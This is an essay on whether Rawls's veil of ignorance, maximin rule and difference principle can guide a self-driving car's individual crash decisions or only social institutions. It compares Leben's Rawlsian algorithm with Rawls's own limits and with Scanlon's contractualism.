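# Can Rawls's original position guide a machine's single decisions, or only institutions?

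## The original position, and the decisions machines make

The original position is an imagined situation that the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) devised to work out what justice requires of a society. In it, free and equal people agree on principles for their society without knowing what place they will have there. The main account is in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), a revised edition of the 1971 book. Rawls meant the principles for a society's main institutions. Some philosophers have since applied the same reasoning to single decisions, such as what a self-driving car should do in the second before a crash. Whether the reasoning works for such decisions depends a good deal on which part of Rawls's theory one applies.

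### The veil of ignorance and the two principles

Earlier philosophers had also used imagined agreements. In the seventeenth century, John Locke asked what government people would consent to if they started with none. Locke's people know everything about themselves, including their wealth and their sex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought this knowledge spoiled the result, because men of property could bargain from a stronger position and everyone else might rationally give up the vote in return for the benefits of political society. In Rawls's original position, therefore, nobody knows their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or aims in life. Rawls called this limit the veil of ignorance. People behind it still know general facts, such as how markets work and how people tend to behave. They also know that they will need rights, opportunities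 and income to pursue whatever they turn out to want.

Rawls supposes that each person in the original position wants to do well for himself and takes no interest in how the others fare. But behind the veil, a selfish person cannot tell which special privileges would benefit him. To take one of Rawls's examples, he will not ask for privileges for people born on a sunny day, because he does not know whether he was.

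Nobody has ever been in this situation, and people are not bound by an agreement they never made. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, answered this objection by calling the original position a "device of representation", a way of laying out what people already think about fair terms and good reasons in order to see what follows. Most people think, for instance, that being rich is no reason to expect everyone else to accept arrangements that favour the rich, so the chooser is not told whether he is rich.

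Rawls argued that people in the original position would choose two principles. Under the first, everyone has the same full set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach and are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last requirement is the difference principle. The basic liberties come first, so a government may not trade them away for economic gain. Both principles apply to what Rawls called the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, legal and economic institutions taken together as one scheme. He singled it out mainly because it shapes people's prospects deeply and from birth.

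### Three tools with different jobs

The veil of ignorance, the maximin rule and the difference principle are separate ideas with different purposes, though they are easily mistaken for one. A person can accept any of them without the other two.

The veil is a test of impartiality. It limits what a chooser may know but leaves open how he should choose. Rawls illustrates this with an argument he goes on to reject. Suppose a society has *n* members with levels of well-being *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ, and a chooser behind the veil assumes that he has an equal chance of being any one of them. His expected well-being is then the average, (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, so he will pick the society with the highest average. A chooser behind the veil can thus arrive at a form of utilitarianism, the main rival to Rawls's own view.

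The maximin rule is a way of choosing under uncertainty. Someone who follows it takes the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls illustrates it with three possible decisions and three circumstances that may or may not obtain, giving the gains and losses in hundreds of dollars:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
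| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The worst results of the three decisions are, in order, a loss of 700 dollars, a loss of 800 and a gain of 500, so a person following maximin takes decision 3. Because maximin ignores probabilities, he would pass up 1,400 dollars for 800 even if circumstance 3 were almost certain. Rawls defended maximin only for unusual choices under uncertainty, in which (roughly) the odds are unknowable, gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little, and the other options could have intolerable results.

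The difference principle is a standard for institutions. In Rawls's example, people who start out in the entrepreneurial class have better prospects in life than people who start out as unskilled workers. This gap is justified only if narrowing it would leave the workers even worse off, for example, because the entrepreneurs' higher rewards make the whole economy more productive. The comparison is between the prospects of broad social positions, each with a "representative" member. The principle also presupposes that people are cooperating and producing something. Rawls says explicitly that he does not have in mind dividing up a fixed stock of goods.

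If two arrangements leave the worst-off position equally well off, the tie is broken by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Economists call this leximin. Rawls, who cited the economist Amartya Sen on the point, called his version the lexical difference principle and doubted that real institutions would ever need it.

People probably confuse the maximin rule with the difference principle because of how a society looks from behind the veil. Its positions are all occupied at once, but a chooser who might turn out to be any of their occupants sees them as outcomes that could happen to him. Looking after the worst-off person then amounts to avoiding the worst result. The resemblance is limited, though, because the outcome a maximin chooser guards against may never happen, whereas somebody will certainly hold the lowest position in a society.

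In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) wrote that the "maximin equity criterion" and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". The first was a name for the difference principle that suited his audience of economists, and he set out to give reasons for it that did not depend on the rule. In 2001 he was still correcting readers on this, and he partly blamed his own earlier exposition.

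### One passenger, four pedestrians

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Leben (2017) used all three tools in a proposal for self-driving cars. Leben suggested that a car facing an unavoidable collision should estimate each person's chance of survival under each possible manoeuvre, then do what a self-interested person would agree to from a fair original position, assuming that such a person chooses by maximin. Leben's later book, *Ethics for Robots*, extends the approach to other autonomous machines, including search and rescue drones.

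*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post about the proposal on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives a simple case with made-up numbers. A self-driving car is carrying one passenger down a city street when four pedestrians stumble out from behind a parked car. The car can either brake, too late to avoid hitting them, or swerve into a wall.

| | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Worst chance | Expected survivors |
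|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

Maximin compares only the worst chances of survival. Since 0.05 is better than 0.01, the car brakes and hits the pedestrians, although swerving would leave almost three more people alive on average. If the two low figures were exchanged, so that a pedestrian hit by the car had a 0.01 chance and a passenger who hit the wall had a 0.05 chance, the car would swerve. In both cases, a difference of four percentage points in the worst chance of survival decides what the car does, regardless of how many people are on each side.

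The veil is not the cause of this. A chooser behind it who assumed an equal chance of being each of the five people would put his probability of surviving at about 0.24 if the car brakes and 0.79 if it swerves, so he would want it to swerve.

The crash case also has a thinner veil than Rawls's. His parties do not even know what kind of society they live in, whereas the chooser in the crash case knows the odds for every person on the scene and is ignorant only of which one he is. This is the "thin" veil that utilitarians such as the economist John Harsanyi prefer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with Rawls's "thick" one.

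A programmer would have to know which of two ways of breaking ties Leben's procedure intends. As Philosophical Disquisitions describes it, the procedure repeats the comparison when the worst chances are equal, much as leximin does. Suppose the passenger's chance in a swerve were 0.05 rather than 0.01, making the worst chance the same for both manoeuvres. Leximin then compares the second worst-off person, who has 0.05 if the car brakes (there are three more pedestrians) and 0.99 if it swerves, so the car swerves. The instruction in the blog post, however, is to eliminate the tied value before comparing again. Taken literally, that removes all four pedestrians at once, leaves a 0.99 on each side, and leads to a random choice.

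The same post defines the "maximin decision rule" as favouring policies that do the most for the worst-off members of society. This is essentially the difference principle, and the post applies it, without using that name, to a case involving five people on a road.

Harsanyi argued against Rawls using the case of doctors who have one dose of a drug and two patients who need it. Their choice has much the same structure as the driverless car's.

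### What it would be to make a category mistake

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". In the best-known example from his *Descartes' myth* (1949), a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and administrative offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything he has seen is organised, and he has misunderstood what kind of thing it is by looking for one more thing of the same sort.

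A category mistake differs from an ordinary error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* contrasts "The number two is blue" with "2 + 2 = 5". The sum is false, whereas many philosophers and linguists hold that the sentence about colour is meaningless. Nobody has yet found a definition of category mistakes that satisfies everyone.

The objection to a Rawlsian car is that Rawls's principle gives no answer in such cases, not that it gives a bad one. If the objection is right, a critic who finds it monstrous to run down four people for the sake of one has found no fault in the difference principle, and an engineer who likes that result cannot claim Rawls's authority for it. If the objection is wrong, the principle does apply to the car, and people can fairly hold the answer against it.

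Another of Ryle's examples is closer to the difference principle. John Doe may be a friend or a stranger to Richard Roe, but not to the Average Taxpayer, whom he will never meet in the street. Rawls's least advantaged "representative man" is similar, because he stands for a social position and the prospects attached to it. Looking for him among the five people in the crash case is a little like expecting to meet the Average Taxpayer.

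The charge is less convincing as a blanket objection. Rawls himself notes that people call particular actions and decisions, not only institutions, just or unjust, so it makes sense to ask whether the car's choice was just. He says only that there is no reason to assume in advance that principles suited to the basic structure hold everywhere else, which is weaker than calling their wider use nonsense. The difference principle may therefore make sense for a car, even if nobody has yet given a reason to adopt it there. The maximin rule can also apply to a single decision, since Rawls's own table describes one, though it may still be a foolish rule to follow on the road.

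So the question has to be put separately for each tool, and also for each kind of thing that someone might use it on. A single decision is what happens in one crash or at one bedside. A decision rule is the standing instruction that a machine applies to every case of a kind. An institution is a public system of rules that assigns people rights and duties, with the basic structure as the largest example. This gives nine combinations:

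| | A single decision | A decision rule | An institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Veil of ignorance** | Which manoeuvre would the five people accept if none knew which of them he or she was? | Which instruction would road users accept if none knew whether he or she would be riding or walking? | Which principles would citizens accept if none knew his or her place in society? |
| **Maximin rule** | Take the manoeuvre whose worst chance of survival is best. | Take the instruction whose worst result, over all the cases it covers, is best. | Take the principles under which the worst position one could end up in is best. |
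| **Difference principle** | Favour whoever is worst off on the scene. | Allow inequalities of risk among road users only if they most benefit the least advantaged. | Allow economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. |

Rawls worked almost entirely on institutions. Leben's self-driving car is harder to classify. It makes single decisions, comparing the survival chances of particular people in one crash at a time, but a manufacturer would have to install the procedure in advance in every car it sold.

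## Why Rawls limited his principles of justice to institutions

Rawls expected his two principles to limit what organisations may do without governing how they run their own affairs. In *Justice as Fairness*, he gives the example of a church, which may excommunicate heretics but may not burn them. The ban on burning protects liberty of conscience, which the first principle guarantees to everyone. Neither principle determines whom the church counts as a heretic or how it chooses its clergy. Similarly, parents may not deprive their children of essential medical care, but the difference principle does not govern how they divide the family's money.

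Rawls used the term "local justice" for the principles that associations and particular institutions follow. He credited Jon Elster's *Local Justice* (1992), a book about how institutions share out scarce goods and burdens. Domestic justice, which concerns the basic structure of one society, is the next level up, followed by global justice, which concerns relations between societies. Rawls started with domestic justice and worked outward to global justice and inward to local justice, which he never dealt with systematically. He wrote that principles for the basic structure "constrain (or limit), but do not determine uniquely" the local ones.

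A hospital with one free bed, for example, could presumably not refuse a patient because of her religion. But it might give the bed to the sickest patient, the one most likely to recover or whoever arrived first, and Rawls's principles do not determine which of these policies it should follow. Rawls also counts firms as associations, so a company that programs a self-driving car seems, at first sight, to face a question of local justice, which he left open.

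In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, Rawls (1978) proposed to work out principles for one subject at a time, in a suitable order, rather than look for first principles that hold equally for every subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the right principles for each subject depend on who the agents are and what constraints they face. A utilitarian would find this approach odd, because utilitarians usually apply one principle to laws, hospitals and private choices alike.

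This explains how principles for institutions could differ from principles for other things, but not why they should. Rawls gave two main reasons for treating the basic structure separately, and his answer to a critic adds a third consideration.

### Fair dealing is not enough

The first reason began as a criticism of Locke. Suppose that everyone starts with a just claim to what they own, and that people then make only fair agreements and respect one another's rights. On a view like Locke's, the resulting distribution of property is just, however many generations later. Rawls objected that this overlooks the conditions under which people make their agreements. A long series of individually unobjectionable agreements can leave a few people with a great deal of wealth. The wealthy then have more political influence, their children have better opportunities, and other people can no longer deal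 with them on fair terms.

In a hypothetical valley with a hundred farms, a few farmers sell their land to neighbours at a fair price in bad years. After three generations, two families own almost all the land, and anyone else who wants to farm must rent from one of them on whatever terms they offer. A rule against fraud or coercion would not have prevented this, because no sale involved either. Nor could any buyer or seller have foreseen the combined effect of all the sales. A tax on inherited land might have prevented it.

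Rawls concluded that a society needs two kinds of principles. One kind applies directly to dealings between individuals and associations, and he gives the law of contract as an example. The other keeps background conditions fair over time, through measures such as inheritance laws and public education. He called this a division of labour. It allows people to buy, sell and pursue their own aims without working out how each transaction will affect the distribution of wealth, because they know other rules regulate it.

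Rawls uses the draft in professional basketball as an illustration. Teams pick new players in the reverse order of their standing in the league, so the champions pick last and the teams stay evenly matched enough for a decent game. The draft helps weak teams, but it gives a referee no reason to award close calls to the losing side. Rawls once described the difference principle as a macro principle, not a micro one, and the draft illustrates that distinction fairly well.

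Rawls's argument is about effects that accumulate, so it does not seem to apply to a car that must either brake or swerve. One crash leaves the distribution of wealth and opportunity about where it was. If anything, Rawls's division of labour groups the car's choice with the referee's call and the sale of a farm, decisions that some other principle should govern, though he does not say which one.

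This argument shows that principles for transactions are not sufficient, but it does not follow that a principle for the background could never also guide a transaction. Rawls kept the two apart partly because people need simple rules, since they cannot keep track of everyone's changing position. This reason matters less for a computer, which can keep track of much more than a person can. There is also some doubt about how much the argument achieves even for institutions. *The Limits of Background Justice* (2014) restates it and argues that it gives less independent support than one might suppose to conclusions about the scope of distributive justice.

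### Prospects from birth

Rawls's second reason is that institutions affect both how well people do and what they want. People are born into a society and usually stay in it until they die. Rawls lists three kinds of luck that affect people's prospects even in a just society: the class they are born into, their native talents and chances to develop them, and their good or bad fortune over the course of life, including illness, accident and unemployment. Institutions determine how much each of these matters. A talent for music develops little in a place with no teachers, and a child who grows up there may never think of becoming a musician, because people base their ambitions partly on what they can realistically expect.

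Religion also influences people deeply, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rawls left it out of the basic structure because many societies have managed without the support of religious institutions. No society can last without rules of property, a way to settle disputes and some form of family. The basic structure is therefore both deeply influential and necessary for people to cooperate.

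Institutions differ from single decisions in the kind of effect they have, not its size, since a crash can affect someone more than any tax law will. The four pedestrians already have aims, abilities and a place in society when they stumble into the road. The car may kill or disable them, but it did not shape the prospects they grew up with. Social cooperation also does not require the car to turn one way rather than the other.

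Rawls includes accidents in his third kind of luck. They raise questions for institutions, such as whether someone whose injuries prevent her from working will fall into poverty. But his reason for starting with the basic structure does not help decide which of several people should have the accident.

Rawls wrote that there was no decisive argument for starting with the basic structure, because everything depends on how well his conception of justice holds together as a whole. So, at least by his standards, someone who begins elsewhere has not made a logical error.

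### Rules that people can plan around

The third consideration comes from Rawls's answer to the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined basketball fans who each gladly pay a little extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, which makes Chamberlain rich and changes the earlier distribution of money. Nozick argued that a government could preserve any favoured distribution only by constantly interfering with people's free choices.

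Rawls replied that the difference principle applies to public systems of rules, whose effects people can foresee, so it interferes with their plans no more continuously than ordinary taxes do. A player who signs a contract can find out what tax he will pay and decide whether the work is worth it, because the government sets the rules in advance. He is then entitled to keep whatever those rules allow.

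This consideration applies poorly to a single decision. People cannot plan their lives around a choice that a car makes once, in the second before a crash, because that choice is not a rule. Suppose the car simply favours whoever is worst off on the scene. In the crash with one passenger and four pedestrians, swapping two small figures was enough to make the car swerve instead of brake. A person stepping off the pavement could not know which figures the car would calculate.

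A manufacturer could publish the procedure, which would make it more like a public rule, but people who knew the procedure might still be unable to predict its results. Unlike a worker calculating her tax from her salary, a pedestrian cannot calculate her chance of survival under each manoeuvre of a car she has not yet seen. An instruction to stay in lane and brake, whatever its other faults, would be much easier to plan around than an instruction to compare survival chances.

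### Dividing goods among people who did not produce them

Rawls distinguished distributive justice, his subject, from what he called allocative justice. In an allocative problem, someone has a given bundle of goods to divide among particular people. She knows their needs and preferences, and they did not cooperate to produce the goods. Rawls mentioned one possible solution, dividing the goods to maximize total satisfaction, but did not endorse it. He saw classical utilitarianism as extending this idea to a whole society over time.

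Rawls rejected treating a whole society's income and wealth as a fixed bundle to be divided, because people produce them, partly in response to what they can keep under the rules, and gain claims to them by doing their part. If a surgeon earns five times as much as a hospital porter, one cannot tell from their incomes alone whether this is fair. One would also need to know whether porters had a fair chance to train as surgeons, and whether surgeons' high pay benefits people with less. If the background rules are just and everyone follows them, Rawls accepts whatever distribution results, an idea he called pure background procedural justice.

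But some problems are allocative. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients has a fixed stock and knows what each patient needs, and whether either of them helped to make the ventilator has little bearing on her choice. Rawls set allocative justice aside, so she needs a principle from somewhere else.

The crash fits the description a little less neatly, because the expected number of survivors depends on what the car does, so there is no fixed quantity of survival to divide. But it resembles the ventilator case in the respects that matter most to Rawls. The people are particular individuals, and none of them owes their chance of survival to a share in a joint product. Roads, brakes and ambulances are products of cooperation, but by the time the car has to choose, these have already been produced, and the choice cannot affect anyone's incentive to produce them.

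Rawls's procedural approach might still bring in facts about the crash that a comparison of survival chances leaves out. He says that we cannot judge a particular distribution without knowing what claims people have under the public rules. On a road, those claims presumably include the right of way. Two crashes with the same survival chances could then call for different treatment if the pedestrians were on a crossing in one and had run across a motorway in the other. Leben's procedure, as applied to the simple case of four pedestrians, takes no account of this difference.

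Harsanyi's case of two patients and one dose of a drug is also allocative. In a note to *The Basic Structure as Subject*, Rawls admitted that he could not reply adequately there to Harsanyi's "forceful objections", but he insisted that he had never offered maximin as "a basis for morality". He had proposed the difference principle, which governs the basic structure alongside other principles. He thought its implications were plausible in normal cases, where everybody is an active participant in society and has physical needs and psychological capacities in a normal range. He put special health care aside for later, so his theory is unlikely to help a hospital decide how to ration treatment for unusual medical needs.

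### Who counts as least advantaged

The difference principle requires inequalities to benefit the least advantaged, so applying it requires knowing who they are. Rawls measures advantage by primary goods, the things citizens need to pursue their aims, whatever those are. These are basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, the powers that go with offices, income and wealth, and what he calls the social bases of self-respect, such as public recognition that all citizens have equal rights. Because everyone in a just society has the same basic liberties and fair opportunities, the least advantaged are the people in the income class with the lowest expectations over a complete life.

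They are not a fixed set of people. Rawls discusses a supposed counterexample with three possible constitutions for India in 1800 and the following shares of primary goods:

| | Indians | British |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Constitution 2 | 120 | 110 |
| Constitution 3 | 115 | 140 |

The difference principle selects the third constitution because its worst-off group has 115, compared with 110 under the second and 100 under the first. The Indians would do better under the second, but the British would then be the worst-off group. "The least advantaged" means whoever does worst under a given constitution, so they may be different people under each one.

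The crash has the same pattern, with the pedestrians worst off if the car brakes and the passenger worst off if it swerves. An engineer who compares the lowest figure under each manoeuvre therefore copies the form of Rawls's comparison correctly. But the engineer's figures measure the chance of surviving the next two seconds, which is not one of Rawls's primary goods, and Rawls compares prospects over a whole life.

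Suppose that the passenger is a cleaner on a low wage and the pedestrians are four wealthy lawyers. If the car brakes, each lawyer has a 0.05 chance of survival, but the cleaner is still the one in the lowest income class, and would be even in the safest seat in the car. A car that followed the difference principle literally would have to look up everyone's income and work out which manoeuvre would most improve the lifetime prospects of low-paid workers as a group. Almost certainly, neither manoeuvre would improve them.

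Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, criticises Rawls for overlooking whether particular people are worse off than they could have been, and argues for a version of the difference principle that one could justify to each person separately. This version would come closer to covering the individuals in a crash, but it still concerns the division of income and wealth among people who work together, not their chances in an emergency.

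### The category-mistake argument

The charge that a Rawlsian car rests on a category mistake is strongest when it concerns the difference principle and a single decision. In its strongest form, it goes as follows:

1. The difference principle ranks systems of institutions by the lifetime prospects of the income class that does worst under each.
2. There is such a class only where people cooperate under public rules and receive different shares of what they produce.
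3. A single crash or triage decision is not a system of that kind. It settles which particular people get a treatment or a better chance of survival.
4. The difference principle therefore gives no ranking of the options in a single decision. It does not favour braking and does not favour swerving.
5. Anyone who obtains a ranking by replacing "the least advantaged" with "the person least likely to survive" has adopted a different principle.
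6. Rawls defended the difference principle mainly by appealing to publicity and to reciprocity between people who produce things together. These reasons do not support the different principle, since the people in a crash are not producing anything and the passenger's better chance is not a reward for contributing to the pedestrians' good.
7. To present the result as what Rawls's principle requires is therefore a category mistake. It takes a principle for ranking institutions to be a principle for choosing among individuals.

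The first two steps are a fair account of what Rawls wrote. As the example of the basketball referee shows, a decision made within an institution need not follow the principle used to judge that institution. This answers a possible objection to the third step, that triage takes place within a health service and crashes within a system of traffic law, both of which are institutions.

If the first four steps are right, the crash is not a proper counterexample to the difference principle. Rawls held that a counterexample must satisfy the assumptions behind the principle it tests.

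The fifth and sixth steps are less damaging than they look. An engineer makes no category mistake if he says openly that he has made a new principle out of an idea from Rawls, though he needs new reasons for it because he cannot rely on Rawls's. Rawls did not rule this out. In a 1985 essay, he treated whether his view could be extended to a general moral conception as a separate question and declined to prejudge it.

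The argument also does not count against the veil of ignorance or the maximin rule. Leben's procedure could rest on those two alone, without the difference principle, though he would still have to defend the assumption that people behind the veil would choose by maximin. The argument is a stronger objection to the blog post that applied the difference principle to five people on a road and called it maximin.

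Rawls also never said exactly where the basic structure ends. He kept his description loose on purpose, because a sharp definition might have prejudged what future conditions would call for. The boundary is uncertain even for ordinary law. Rawls counted legally recognised forms of property as part of the basic structure but mentioned contract law among the rules that apply directly to agreements. According to *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law*, the conventional reading places all private law outside the basic structure, which then consists roughly of constitutional liberties, taxes and transfers. The article treats that reading as open to question.

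Even with this vagueness, the difference principle is hard to apply to one crash, because no plausible boundary would make a single swerve part of a society's basic structure. There is a stronger case for applying it to a standing instruction that governs millions of cars. That instruction is at least general and lasting, and a government could require it by law, so the third step of the argument does not obviously exclude it.

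## What the original position says about individuals and particular cases

In *A Theory of Justice*, the original position bears on what individuals owe one another, but through different principles from those that apply to taxes. The difference principle does not govern how individuals treat one another. Rawls has the people in the original position choose principles for the basic structure first. They then choose principles for individuals, principles for relations between states and, last, rules for what to do when principles conflict. On this account, an act or an institution is right if it accords with the principles they would accept for "things of its kind".

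### Duties to strangers

Rawls distinguishes obligations from natural duties. People take on obligations by their own choices, such as making a promise, running for office or joining a game. Rawls derives all obligations from the principle of fairness, which requires anyone who voluntarily accepts the benefits of a just institution to do their part under its rules. Natural duties apply regardless of such choices, and include helping someone in danger, if one can do so without excessive risk, and not injuring people or causing unnecessary suffering. A driver has these duties to a pedestrian she has never met, and would have them even if there were no traffic laws.

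Rawls gives two reasons why people in the original position would choose a duty to help. The first is that help usually benefits the person in need far more than it burdens the helper. As long as someone's chance of needing help is not much smaller than her chance of having to give it, she can expect to gain from the duty. Here Rawls weighs likely gains against likely losses, much as in equal-chance reasoning, rather than using maximin. The second reason, which Rawls thought more important, is that people can trust one another if they know others would help them, and this trust is valuable even to someone who never needs help.

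Rawls did not think the parties in the original position would choose the principle of utility as a general standard for individuals. A legislator who followed it might have to vote for one bill because it produced the most satisfaction, while the two principles of justice required her to vote for another. He acknowledged that this conflict does not arise outside institutions, and that the principle of utility might have a place in some limited contexts.

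The natural duties apply more directly to the crash than the difference principle does, but they do not settle it. Suppose a human driver is alone in her car when the four pedestrians stumble out. The duty to help would not require her to swerve into a wall and die. But if she brakes, she will hit four people, and Rawls does not include an exemption for personal risk in the duty not to injure. In a driverless car, the duties presumably fall on its designers, who have a duty not to injure the passenger as well as the pedestrians. Rawls found it plausible that duties not to harm outweigh duties to help, but that ranking does not help to choose between two duties not to harm.

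Rawls admitted he did not know how to settle conflicts between duties, or even whether a systematic solution was possible. He thought the theory of the basic structure was simpler, because general rules apply to so many cases that the complications of particular ones tend to cancel out.

### The wider theory that Rawls set aside

Early in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggests that if his account of justice succeeded reasonably well, the next step would be to study a more general theory, "rightness as fairness", with principles for all the virtues. Readers might have expected a Rawlsian ethics of car crashes to be part of that theory. Even the more general theory would cover only relations between people, leaving out animals and the rest of nature.

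Thirty years later, in the preface to *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls conceded that readers could reasonably have taken his theory for part of a complete moral doctrine. He now presented it only as a political conception. Citizens of a free society hold many different religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, so they would disagree about a general theory of right conduct, and he wanted a conception of justice they could all support.

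After this withdrawal, anyone who extends the original position to the whole of ethics is taking up a project that Rawls himself had abandoned, though the withdrawal does not show that there is no duty to help a stranger. Self-driving cars may still raise the kind of political questions that Rawls continued to address. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* applies his later work to these cars. It argues that proposed solutions run into the same disagreement between moral doctrines, and that answers to fundamental political questions must in principle be acceptable to every reasonable citizen.

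### From principles to a particular crash

Rawls also described how principles chosen in the original position come to bear on particular cases. He called this the four-stage sequence and took the idea from the history of the United States Constitution. People learn more at each stage:

| Stage | What people decide | What they know | What the veil still hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | Principles of justice and principles for individuals | General facts, such as how economies work | What their own society is like, and who they are in it |
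| Constitutional convention | The powers of government and the basic rights of citizens | Also their society's size, resources, wealth and political culture | Facts about particular individuals, including themselves |
| Legislature | Laws and economic and social policies | The full range of general facts about their society | Particular facts about themselves |
| Application | How the rules apply to particular cases | Everything | Nothing |

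At each stage, people know what they need to apply the principles intelligently, but nothing likely to bias them. Judges, officials and ordinary citizens act at the last stage, when the rules are already in place and apply to people because of their particular characteristics and circumstances. A judge, for example, has to know who signed the contract, and a tax inspector has to know how much each person earned.

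The sequence is a way of reasoning about justice and does not describe real parliaments, whose members know whether they own a car. But it shows fairly clearly where a rule for cars would come from. People in the original position could not write one, because they do not know whether their society has cars. At the constitutional convention, they might give a legislature the power to make traffic law, and protect rights that would stop it from ordering cars to spare members of one religion first. The legislators would know how many people ride or walk, how often crashes happen and how reliably a car can detect a pedestrian, but not whether they themselves mostly ride or walk.

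Suppose they decide that a car must protect pedestrians on a marked crossing, even at some risk to its passengers, but need not leave the road to avoid people who have run across a motorway. They might have chosen a different rule. Rawls accepts that several laws can be equally just, in which case a just legislature settles the matter by enacting one of them. (A company's own programming is harder to place, since it is as general as a law but no legislature has passed it.)

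The car chooses between braking and swerving at the last stage. To apply the rule, it needs to detect whether the four pedestrians are on a crossing. Rawls's full veil would hide this, along with the fact that there were any pedestrians.

Leben's thinner veil avoids that absurdity, but his chooser wants only to survive, so he would pick the same manoeuvre whether or not the pedestrians were on a crossing, even though the rule depends on that fact.

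It is also unclear what a veil would achieve at this stage. Its purpose is to stop people from favouring themselves, and a car has nothing to gain from a crash. A manufacturer may gain from favouring passengers, since it sells cars to them and not to the people the cars might hit. But this bias would affect the instructions the company writes long before any crash, so a veil could be useful there.

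Rawls's last stage presupposes a full system of rules, but the law may not cover a crash like this one. His treatment of another hard case suggests going back to an earlier stage to find the missing rule. When citizens wonder whether they must obey an unjust law, he has them work out the relevant principles from the original position, then apply them to their own situation with full knowledge of it.

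### Justifying a rule and justifying an act

The four-stage sequence resembles a distinction Rawls drew much earlier in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), which defends utilitarianism against some standard objections. The essay separates the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an act that falls under it. Rawls used "practice" to mean an activity defined by a system of rules, such as a game or a trial. If a boy asks his father why a certain man is in jail, the answer is that the man robbed a bank, which is the kind of reason a judge gives. If he asks why people put one another in jail at all, the answer is that it protects everyone else, which is the kind of reason a legislator gives.

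Critics had objected that a utilitarian would have to approve of framing an innocent man if this would stop a wave of terrible crimes. Rawls replied that the critics had not said who would have the power to do this. He imagined an institution called "telishment", whose officials may arrange the conviction of an innocent person whenever they think it best for society. These officials would be hard to keep in check. Citizens would not know whether a convicted man was guilty, and each would wonder whether he might be next. An act that seems beneficial on its own can look much worse as part of a standing arrangement.

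The same applies to an argument for swerving that counts only the lives at stake in one crash. If cars always sacrificed one passenger to save a larger group, a few teenagers could endanger a passenger by jumping into the road as a joke, and some owners would probably try to disable the feature. The rule might still be the best one available, but counting the lives at stake in a single crash cannot show that.

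Rawls went further and argued that someone who takes part in a practice cannot reopen its rules in each case. A baseball batter cannot ask for a fourth strike on the grounds that it would be best on the whole this time. Striking out exists only because the rules of baseball define it. Rawls contrasted such rules with rules of thumb, which summarise past decisions and which people may set aside in an unusual case.

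Traffic rules seem to be a mixture. Nobody could have the right of way without them, but a car could still hit someone if they didn't exist. An engineer can therefore ask whether a car should ever break the rules to save a life, despite Rawls's logical point about baseball. On his account, even the practice of promising may allow someone to defend breaking a promise on the grounds that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences. His more practical argument, that deciding every case on its merits leads to confusion, applies better to roads.

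### A test without a veil

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a theory of what individuals owe one another that doesn't use the veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* takes its definition of wrongness from his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Roughly, an act is wrong if it would break any set of general principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

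People applying Scanlon's test know who they are. Someone who objects to a principle because it would burden her has to consider how the alternatives would burden other people. If every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily, she cannot reasonably reject the principle on that ground. People in Scanlon's theory take account of others because they want to be able to justify their conduct to one another, whereas people in Rawls's original position do so because they are self-interested and might turn out to be anyone.

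Scanlon's contractualism is about individual conduct, but it tests principles rather than single acts. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, explains this partly by people's need for security, and discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If one compares only these effects, White seems to have the stronger claim. But under a principle that entitled people to any organ from which they would benefit more than its owner, White could lose his new organ to someone who would benefit from it even more. Scanlon thinks this weakens White's objection so much that Grey may keep his organ, though he accepts that others may disagree.

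In the crash, under Scanlon's test, we would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle permitting cars to brake in such cases, or one permitting them to swerve. Passengers have reason to want a car that will not drive them into a wall, and pedestrians have reason to want to cross a street safely. Most people have both reasons because they are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, but a person who never rides in a car can object on her own behalf.

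Scanlon holds that it is wrong to violate a widely accepted practice if people need a practice of that kind and the accepted one is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome. Reasonable traffic rules would presumably qualify, so the right of way matters on his view too.

*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* applies a similar test to legislation. It says that any mandatory rule for these cars must be one that no member of society could reasonably reject, and it describes this requirement as a well-accepted liberal principle.

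How the test treats the number of people affected depends on the version of Scanlon's theory. Scanlon originally compared objections one at a time. Swerving would reduce the passenger's chance of survival by 0.98, and braking would reduce each pedestrian's by 0.94. If only these losses mattered, the passenger would have the strongest single objection, and the pedestrians could not combine theirs against it. The car could then brake, as it does under maximin, though maximin compares how badly off people would end up rather than how much each would lose.

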